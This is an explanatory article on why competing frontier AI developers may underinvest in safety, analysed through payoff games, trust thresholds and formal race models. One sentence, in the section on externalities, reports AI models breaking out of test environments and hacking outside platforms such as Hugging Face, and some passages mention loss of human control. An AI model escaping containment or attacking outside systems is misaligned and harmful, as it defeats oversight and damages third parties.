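# Safety cooperation among competing AI companies as a collective action problem

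## Why rival AI companies may spend too little on safety

AI companies cooperate on safety when each keeps to an agreed or expected level of safety effort, although any of them could move faster or earn more by falling below it. A company defects if it falls below that level for speed or money. This is a collective action problem if all the companies would gain from cooperating together but each expects to do better by defecting. The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

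Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push safety below both the level society would want and the level the companies themselves would prefer. Companies have a self-interested reason to cooperate only if they too end up worse off. If only the public loses, the remedy has to come from outside the industry. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much spending society might want. It found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the risk could be justified in most of the scenarios modelled, even giving no weight to future generations.

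### What safety costs a developer

A developer that wants a safe system pays for data curation, testing, studies of the system's social effects and sometimes new technical research. It may also have to accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a capped speed, or abandon a profitable one, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

Safety work can also delay a company's models, and how much the delay hurts the company depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first large-scale stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that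 included alignment, which means trying to make a model behave as people intend. It postponed some product launches too (*Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, IANS, 2026). Any rival that kept to its own schedule gained at least six weeks on Anthropic.

### Why customers, courts and regulators may not repay it

In most industries, a company recoups much of what it spends on safety. Customers pay more for safe products, and a company that sells them is less likely to face regulators' fines or court orders to compensate victims. Askell and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough in AI.

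Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. The buyer of a large AI model cannot inspect it for safety, just as an airline passenger cannot inspect the aircraft's software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Developers also have trouble measuring how risky a model is, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety without meaning to.

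This weakness does not apply equally to all failures. Chatbots that invent facts annoy customers every day, so a company that fixed the problem would win business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled such everyday errors in a market where one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally made those firms invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit, but the supplier could still underinvest because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. The market incentive looks weakest for catastrophes, which Tsoy leaves out of the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that work to prevent rare and uncertain disasters gives a company no reliable edge over its competitors.

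Many harms also fall on people who never bought the product. Economists call these harms negative externalities, and neither buyer nor seller has a financial reason to take them into account. AI models have already broken out of test environments and hacked outside platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to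 investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

Liability law can make a company pay for harm it causes, but only up to what the company owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay in full for the damage it might cause. For example, a developer worth $80 billion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $80 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.8 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the danger entirely.

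How many developers would be unable to pay for a disaster depends on its size. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, put the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion and judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a bill of that size, while most start-ups probably could not, with Anthropic a possible exception. That assessment soon became dated, as Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even in 2025, Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem and placed more weight on the race for market share. The argument about inability to pay still applies to losses far above $20 billion. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can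 cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Regulation could fill these gaps, but Askell and colleagues expected it to be hard to get right because regulators need a detailed grasp of the technology, companies can move to another country, and rules written after an accident may come too late. They also warned against assuming that companies are driven only by profit. People who run and staff AI companies care what their products do, and this mostly pushes towards caution. Treating companies as pure profit-seekers gives a worst case, and can encourage them to behave that way.

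### How competition adds to the pressure

Suppose two companies each have an even chance of being first to release a new kind of system. If one drops a month of testing, its chance rises to 60% and the other's falls to 40%. The other can return to an even chance by dropping a month of testing too. Both companies then have the same chance as at the start, but their systems are less safe.

With more than two companies, a cut in safety by one lowers the expected rank of all the others and gives them a reason to cut as well. Askell and colleagues think this race to the bottom could continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) goes further, with a model in which firms race towards human-level AI once there are enough of them, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

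AI companies compete for the lead, and each bears only part of the hazard it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effects of these two incentives. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend it to 69 months. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, competition for the lead accounts for 65% of the extra danger on average, and the companies' partial exposure to the hazard accounts for the rest. If the chance is 25%, competition's share is 44%. These figures are illustrative, because Gan assumed how much the racing companies spend on research and then fitted the strength of the competition to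 match.

The argument that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on safety assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage. A company that arrives first may lock in customers, keep its methods secret, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But late movers can copy the leader's research, know more about what customers want, and face clearer rules. Some business scholars hold that late movers win more often than not, in which case a careful AI company would lose little by taking its time. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They add that companies competing indefinitely to stay ahead have the same reason to hurry as those racing to finish first, as long as the gap between them is small.

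Another objection is that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell discussed this in a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, and the 2019 paper suggests that regulation, lawsuits and lost sales make an unsafe drug so expensive for its maker that even the "bottom" is a level of safety most people accept. If that is right, drug companies keep their products acceptably safe because they have to pay for their failures, and AI companies so far pay for fewer of theirs. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, had seen a similar race to the bottom in the car and chemical industries and expected AI to be worse, because the winner may take everything.

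### Four games the companies might be playing

Game theory can specify exactly what each company is assumed to want. In the tables below, companies A and B each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither company can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays whatever the other does, yet mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation.

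| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, a company with a careful rival can win the market by hurrying, and a company with a hasty rival has to hurry to keep up. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry.

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, two companies would each rather share a safe market than win a dangerous one. Each would cut corners on safety only if it feared that the other would.

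| Assurance game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria here, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If the payoffs are amounts of money and B cooperates with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. Askell and colleagues point out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble this game, since a company that defects now can expect retaliation later.

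Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other. Swerving is humiliating, but a collision is worse.

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

For AI companies, this means that two reckless developers are so much more dangerous than one that a company does better to hold back if its rival is racing. Leaving aside random choices, one company is careful and the other is reckless in each equilibrium. Trust therefore encourages racing, because the surer a company is that its rival will be careful, the more reason it has to race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda gives a reason to doubt that the game fits. A catastrophe would also hit a company that had stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

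Companies are in a game called Deadlock if they prefer racing even when everyone else races too, perhaps because they think the danger is small or the benefits of early AI are very large.

| Deadlock | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In this case, the companies have no shared gain from cooperating, although the public may still suffer if they don't. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer who sees two companies racing cannot tell from that alone whether both would prefer to cooperate.

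A company's estimate of the danger can change which game it is in. Suppose the first company to arrive wins a prize of 100. Two careful companies run no risk and expect 50 each. A company that defects against a careful rival is certain to win, but with probability *d* it causes a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so it expects 100(1 − *d*). The careful rival gets nothing whether or not there is a disaster, so defecting is always the better reply to a defector. If *d* is 20%, defecting against a careful rival is worth 80, compared with 50 for cooperating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *d* is 60%, defecting is worth only 40, and the game is an assurance game. The switch comes at 50%, or at 10% if a disaster would also destroy other things that the company values at 400.

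Writers on rivalry between states have taken similar approaches. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to winner-takes-all, and treats loss of control over AI as harmful to both the developer and its rival. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* includes sliders where readers can enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

The two-by-two tables leave a good deal out. Companies can cooperate by degrees, defect without intending to, or misread what a rival has done.

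### Public goods and weakest links

With more than two companies, the outcome depends on how their separate efforts combine. Some safety work, such as published research on controlling AI models, is a public good. It benefits every company whether or not that company paid for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others.

In a simple model with five companies, each unit of safety spending costs the spender 1 and produces benefits of 3, shared equally among all five. The spender gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4, which means a company that seeks only its own profit will not spend, whatever the others do. Yet if all five spent one unit, each would receive 3, for a net gain of 2. A company that spent nothing while the other four each spent one unit would gain even more, 2.4. With only two companies, a spender would get back 1.5 for every 1 it spent, so spending would be profitable even if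 the other company spent nothing.

A company can keep some safety work to itself, such as a fix for its own chatbot. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a paper written with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) notes that private and group interests are easier to align when those who don't contribute can be excluded from the benefit. Some findings are also risky to share. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* describes a tension between spreading safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

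In a weakest-link case, the least careful company sets the level of safety for everyone. Suppose each of the five companies receives 3 if all of them spend their unit, and nothing if even one does not. A company that is sure the other four will spend will do so too, because it nets 2. If any of them does not, it loses its unit. Spending is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all four others spend is above one third. If they decide independently and are equally likely to spend, each must be at least about 76% likely to do so. This is a five-player assurance game, and getting every company to spend becomes harder as more join.

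Some of the largest AI risks are of this kind. Trout argues that a major AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Gan's model lies between the two cases, since every company's research adds to the danger. A company that slows down alone reduces the risk, but by much less than a rule that binds every company would.

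### How researchers have tested the argument

Formal models show what follows from assumed payoffs, but they cannot establish which kind of payoffs AI companies face. Experiments record how people behave in an artificial race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The histories of nuclear power, chemicals and aviation show how rivals in other dangerous industries have policed one another. Surveys and public statements give some evidence of what developers believe about the risk, which conduct alone cannot reveal. Market data and the companies' own record, including the slowdown pledges of autumn 2026, show what the companies do when safety slows them down or costs them money.

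## Five conditions that make cooperation more likely

Whether an AI company keeps to a safe standard depends on what it stands to gain or lose and on what it expects its rivals to do. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, where trust is the probability *p* that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The other four concern the company's own payoffs.

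| The company's payoff | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Company defects | *c* | *d* |

Outside games like chicken, a company has more reason to cooperate as *p*, *a* and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the paper, illustrates each condition. The letters here match the paper's table and main list of conditions, but one of its footnotes swaps *b* and *c*.

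| Condition | Change | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that kept using it did them little harm |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard does not fit most devices |
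| Shared downside | *d* falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants |

The payoffs are the company's own estimates, so they can change when the company learns something new. A company that discovers its untested model is more dangerous than it thought will lower its estimates of *c* and *d*. Customers, courts and regulators also change the payoffs. If customers pay more for safe products, *a* and *b* rise, and if regulators fine unsafe ones, *c* and *d* fall.

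In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave the same five conditions for cooperation among states that would all prefer peace but arm out of fear of one another. Askell and colleagues do not cite the article, and seem to have derived the list from the payoff table, as Jervis did.

### How much trust a company needs

A company expects *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* from cooperating and *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d* from defecting. Cooperating is the better choice when

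*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*)

The left side is what the company gains by matching a careful rival instead of exploiting it, multiplied by the chance that the rival is careful. The right side is what it loses by being careful alone, multiplied by the chance that the rival is not. In an assurance game *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, so the inequality becomes

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

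The fraction on the right is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival cooperating at which cooperating is the better choice. If *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A company that thought its rival 60% likely to cooperate would defect, even though both companies like mutual cooperation best.

Improving any one of the four payoffs by one unit lowers the threshold to one half. The effect of a second unit depends on which payoff it improves.

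| Condition | Payoff | Threshold after one unit | Threshold after two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | *a* from 4 to 5, then 6 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Low exposure | *b* from 0 to 1, then 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Low advantage | *c* from 3 to 2, then 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Shared downside | *d* from 2 to 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

When *b* equals *d*, a company that cooperates alone is no worse off than if it had also defected, so any chance that its rival will cooperate is enough reason to cooperate. Raising *a* or lowering *c* reduces the threshold but never brings it to zero.

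This fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve without food today may chase the rabbit despite preferring venison and trusting the other hunters. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis's example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly be catastrophic. For Jervis, conditions are best for cooperation when a state loses little if others cheat but a lot if cooperation collapses, which in the table means a high *b* and a low *d*.

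Laboratory evidence suggests that the threshold affects whether people cooperate but does not fully determine it. In *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People often failed to reach the outcome that was best for both. They cooperated more when cooperating was "risk dominant", meaning in these games that the threshold was below one half. Behaviour still varied widely, and part of that variation depended on how far the threshold was from one half.

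### When trust is not enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough to make a company cooperate. Let *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, and let *p* be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Defecting is worth one unit more for any *p*, so a company will defect even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate.

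*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI risk scenarios written as games, includes one in which two fictional developers negotiate an informal standard against criminal misuse of their models. If both enforce strict safeguards, they lose some lucrative customers but satisfy regulators. If one quietly loosens its safeguards while the other enforces them, it gains the risky customers and gets its best possible result, while the careful company gets its worst. Even if each safety team convinced the other of its sincerity, neither company's best choice would change.

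The payoffs have to change instead, and the effect depends on which ones change. In the numerical example, a penalty that cuts *c* from 4 to 2 produces an assurance game with a threshold of one half. Raising *a* from 3 to 5 has the same effect. But if only *b* changes, rising from 0 to 2, the game becomes chicken. A company then does better to cooperate only if its rival is less than 50% likely to do so, which means that trusting the rival to cooperate is a reason not to. Lowering *d* far enough, for instance by convincing both companies that a two-way race would be ruinous, also produces chicken. In practice such a warning would usually lower *c* as well, since one reckless company may be enough to cause a disaster.

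In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the payoffs from racing are lower than in a prisoner's dilemma. They consider states competing to build AI that matches the most competent humans in every field. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 2. They lower *d* to 1 because racing increases several risks, including war and the loss of human control over AI. They then lower *c* to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the others, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

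This achieves little by itself, as the threshold formula shows. With *a* and *c* both at 3, the threshold is 1 / (0 + 1), or 100%. Holding back is as good as racing if the rival is certain to hold back, and worse if there is any doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying heavily on the exact numbers, but any numbers ranked in the same order give the same result. Their case therefore depends on two further claims, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings extra benefits. If those benefits raised *a* by one unit, the threshold would fall to 50%.

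### How trust and incentives feed each other

A fine for releasing an untested model would weaken each company's own reason to defect, which would lower the threshold for cooperation. Each company would also know that its rival faces the same fine, so it would have more reason to expect the rival to cooperate, which would raise *p*.

The process can also run the other way. When two companies are almost level, a small cut in safety could decide which one leads, so *c* is high. Each knows that the other is tempted, so *p* falls. In Jervis's account of the stag hunt, a hunter who voices a suspicion that others will defect makes them more likely to defect, because they now doubt that hunter too. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness is useful because it stops a single mistake or misreading from starting a spiral of distrust.

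When companies deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation reduces *c* and the prospect of continued cooperation increases *a*. This works only if the rival's behaviour depends on the company's own, because a rival that would be careful regardless gives the company no reason to be careful in return. Askell and colleagues think their one-off game probably makes the problem look harder than it is, because it leaves out these effects. But they note that very rapid AI progress could give companies few chances to respond to one another, which would make the real race more like a one-off game. In later models, including the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change their speed at any time.

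### Four strategies for improving the conditions

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies and name the conditions that each would improve.

Companies and researchers can correct false beliefs about AI development. Some people wrongly think they can ignore safety risks, or they overestimate how much the companies' interests conflict. Others care too much about doing better than a rival and too little about how well they do themselves. Correcting these beliefs changes a company's estimates of all four payoffs. If companies also state their shared concerns publicly, each knows that the others hold them, which builds trust. Correcting beliefs helps only if the truth favours cooperation. A company that learned its rival was less worried about safety than it had thought would have less reason to cooperate.

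Companies can also work together on research, such as methods for proving that a system behaves as specified, or defences against faked audio and video. Shared solutions to safety problems reduce both exposure and advantage. Working together lets each company see what the others are doing, which the paper connects with high trust and shared downside. Joint projects with public benefits make the shared upside easier to see. Askell and colleagues found little active collaboration of this kind between institutions in 2019. Companies are reluctant to publish some results and often cannot separate their research from their product plans.

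Opening AI development to outside scrutiny mainly affects trust, exposure and advantage. A developer might explain its release decisions, admit visitors to its laboratory or pay outsiders to find flaws. A rival then has better grounds for believing its promises, and a company that cheats is more likely to get caught. Askell and colleagues recommend doing this in small steps, with each side disclosing a little more as the other does, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any step. They do not recommend complete openness, which could reveal private data or give dangerous systems to people who would misuse them.

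Their last strategy is to reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. These incentives include public praise and criticism, money, legal penalties and early access to the newest computing hardware. They argue that this would improve all five conditions if done well.

The payoff table is a better guide than the list of conditions to where a company or government should start, because almost every strategy improves almost every condition. In an assurance game, openness may be enough, because the companies already want to cooperate and only need to believe each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need rewards or penalties large enough to make defecting alone less attractive than mutual cooperation. Openness can still help there by revealing cheats so that they can be penalized.

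### Partial, accidental and hidden defection

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that dividing conduct into cooperation and defection is too simple. Suppose two companies promise "thorough" testing, and one spends eight weeks on it while the other spends five. The second company may believe it has kept its promise. Unless the agreement specifies what counts as thorough, the first cannot tell whether to retaliate, and both can gradually reduce their testing without either clearly breaking the promise.

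A company can also defect by accident, perhaps because nobody there foresaw what a missing test would lead to. In the example with a threshold of two thirds, suppose a company is 75% sure that its rival intends to cooperate. If rivals with good intentions still fall short one time in five, the chance that the rival will cooperate is 60%. That is below the threshold, so the company should defect. In that case, better testing methods might do more for cooperation than further assurances of good faith.

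Hidden conduct is a particular problem for arrangements that rely on retaliation. Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that such arrangements depend partly on the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) addresses some of the same concern by exploring ways for outsiders to verify what AI developers claim.

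### More than two companies, or no common gain

The payoff table covers only two companies, and Askell and colleagues leave open how the number of developers affects the problem. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) simulated 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20. Each researcher could make a sacrifice to follow an ethical norm, or ignore it. If too few members of a group followed the norm, everyone in the group risked losing part of what they had. Researchers tended to copy others who were doing better. Cooperation spread more easily when groups were small, the norm required little sacrifice, and researchers thought that failure was likely and would have serious consequences.

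Group size matters because a member gains from following the norm only if its contribution might decide whether the group succeeds, which is more likely in a small group. Suppose at least half the group must follow the norm, each of the other members is 50% likely to do so, and failure would make everyone lose, on average, half of what they have. In a group of two, a member's contribution is decisive 50% of the time, so it is worth 25% of what that member has. In a group of 20, it is decisive about 18% of the time, so it is worth about 9%. If following the norm means giving up 10%, a member gains on average by following it in the group of two but loses in the group of 20.

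There are few frontier developers, which is encouraging, but LaCroix and Mohseni also found that cooperation is less likely to succeed when a larger share of the group has to take part. In a weakest-link case, every developer has to take part. Their model also assumes that people who say they will cooperate actually do.

Trust doesn't help either if the companies see no common gain, as in Deadlock, where *d* is greater than *a*. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* shows how a small risk can create a Deadlock. A player earns 1 per round if both develop safely and 2 if both develop unsafely, and the winner receives a prize of 100. Over a race of average length, two equally matched players who always choose safety can expect 59 each. Two who never do can expect 68 each, before accounting for the risk that they lose everything because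 of their unsafe choices. Mutual safety is better only if that risk is above about 13%. At a 10% risk, each player would expect about 61 from racing, and would be right to prefer it if they cared only about their own winnings.

Sometimes one company gains from cooperation and the other loses. Suppose a leader expects a payoff of 6 if both companies race and 5 if both are careful, while a follower expects 1 if both race and 4 if both are careful. Being careful raises the total from 7 to 9, but the leader has no reason to agree. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation becomes more likely if the companies can redistribute the gains. Here, if the follower paid the leader more than 1 but less than 3, both would be better off than if they raced.

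## Models in which firms choose their level of safety once

Several formal models let a company choose any level of safety, from no precautions to every precaution available, rather than only cooperate or defect as in the payoff tables. Each company chooses once and cannot revise its choice after seeing what its rivals have done.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Taking full precautions lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would.

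A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much worse it rates a rival's safe success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

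(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3. That would be worth about 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.25 from letting the leader win. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

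The most capable team wins in every equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues calculate. That team would also win if every team took full precautions, so cutting precautions increases the danger without changing who wins.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, the leading team tends to be far ahead and a team gains little by skimping on precautions, so the race is safer. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

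### Why knowing rivals' positions can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any capability, not even its own, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the problem is. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, all capabilities are public. For μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
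|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

If a team that knows nothing lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises on average by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. It also takes on an extra risk of ε in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), which gives full safety for two teams and 0.4 for five. Each added team makes every other team less likely to win, and so less concerned about how dangerous its own AI would be.

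When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut its safety. A leader with a long lead can keep its safety high, but in the two-team example this doesn't offset the added risk from close races, because uninformed teams were already fully safe. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risk, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

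The race is always safest when teams have no information, but whether public or private information is safer can vary. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is 5, going from two teams to five at an enmity of 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

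These results concern what teams know about one another's capabilities, so they do not directly contradict Askell and colleagues, who recommend openness about conduct, such as how much a company spends on safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Companies may struggle to disclose one kind of information without the other, since a test showing that a model can do something dangerous also shows how capable it is. Frontier developers publish many of their models' test scores, which puts them closest to the case in which capabilities are public, although the length of their leads would have to be measured.

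### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and split them among more firms. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. They find that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so human-level AI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster.

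A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose an industry has 90 units of resources. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and if it wins, the probability that its AI is safe is the fraction of its budget it spent on safety. Each firm cares only about winning with a safe AI. Two firms with 45 units each would spend 15 each on speed, leaving 60 units in total for safety. Five firms with 18 units each would spend 8 each on speed, leaving 50. The chance of disaster rises from 33% to 44%, even though the industry's total resources are the same.

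In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AI closer, but the effect on the risk depends on the number of firms. When there are so many firms that they race despite a negative expected value, extra resources make disaster more likely. With fewer firms, extra resources can make disaster less likely because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago News that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

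In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep up. Even without a rule, a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to a slower and safer approach. The firm's competitors should then slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work. How much they would slow down depends on why they were racing.

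### Discounting, harm to others and the contest for the prize

Gan divides the pressure to race into three parts and measures each by how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. Delay can reduce danger because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard rate at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan adds up the monthly rates over the whole period, so a month of delay that removes "1%" lowers this total by 0.01.

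Suppose first that a common rule delays all three labs by a month. They receive their profits a month later, which lowers the present value of those profits by 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year. They would accept the delay if it removed at least 0.25% of hazard.

A lab that delays alone bears the same cost but makes only one of the three development efforts safer, and it ignores the benefit to the other two labs. It will therefore accept a month of delay only if the same delay by all three labs would remove at least three times as much hazard, or 0.75% instead of 0.25%. The additional 0.50% is due to harm to others.

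A month's delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The prize makes up half of the lab's expected payoff, so the delay lowers that payoff by about 2.5%. Multiplying by three for the same reason as before gives 7.5%.

| Reason to hurry | Hazard that a month of delay must remove |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% |
| Harm to others | 0.50% |
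| Contest for the prize | 7.5% |
| Total for a racing lab | about 8.3% |

The contest is by far the largest part, but Gan did not measure it. The racing labs' 18 months and 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that each racing lab spends half its computing power on capability research. At that pace, a month of delay would remove 8.3% of hazard, yet the labs refuse to delay. Discounting and harm to others explain only 0.75%, so Gan makes the contest strong enough to explain the rest. If labs were racing because they underestimated the danger, Gan would be wrongly attributing their haste to the contest.

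The fitted contest implies that a lab one year ahead of two equally placed rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the prize, up from 33% if all three were level. This prediction can be compared with real markets.

Gan then removes the causes of racing one at a time:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Labs count all the harm from their own research | 3.1% | 33% |
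| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
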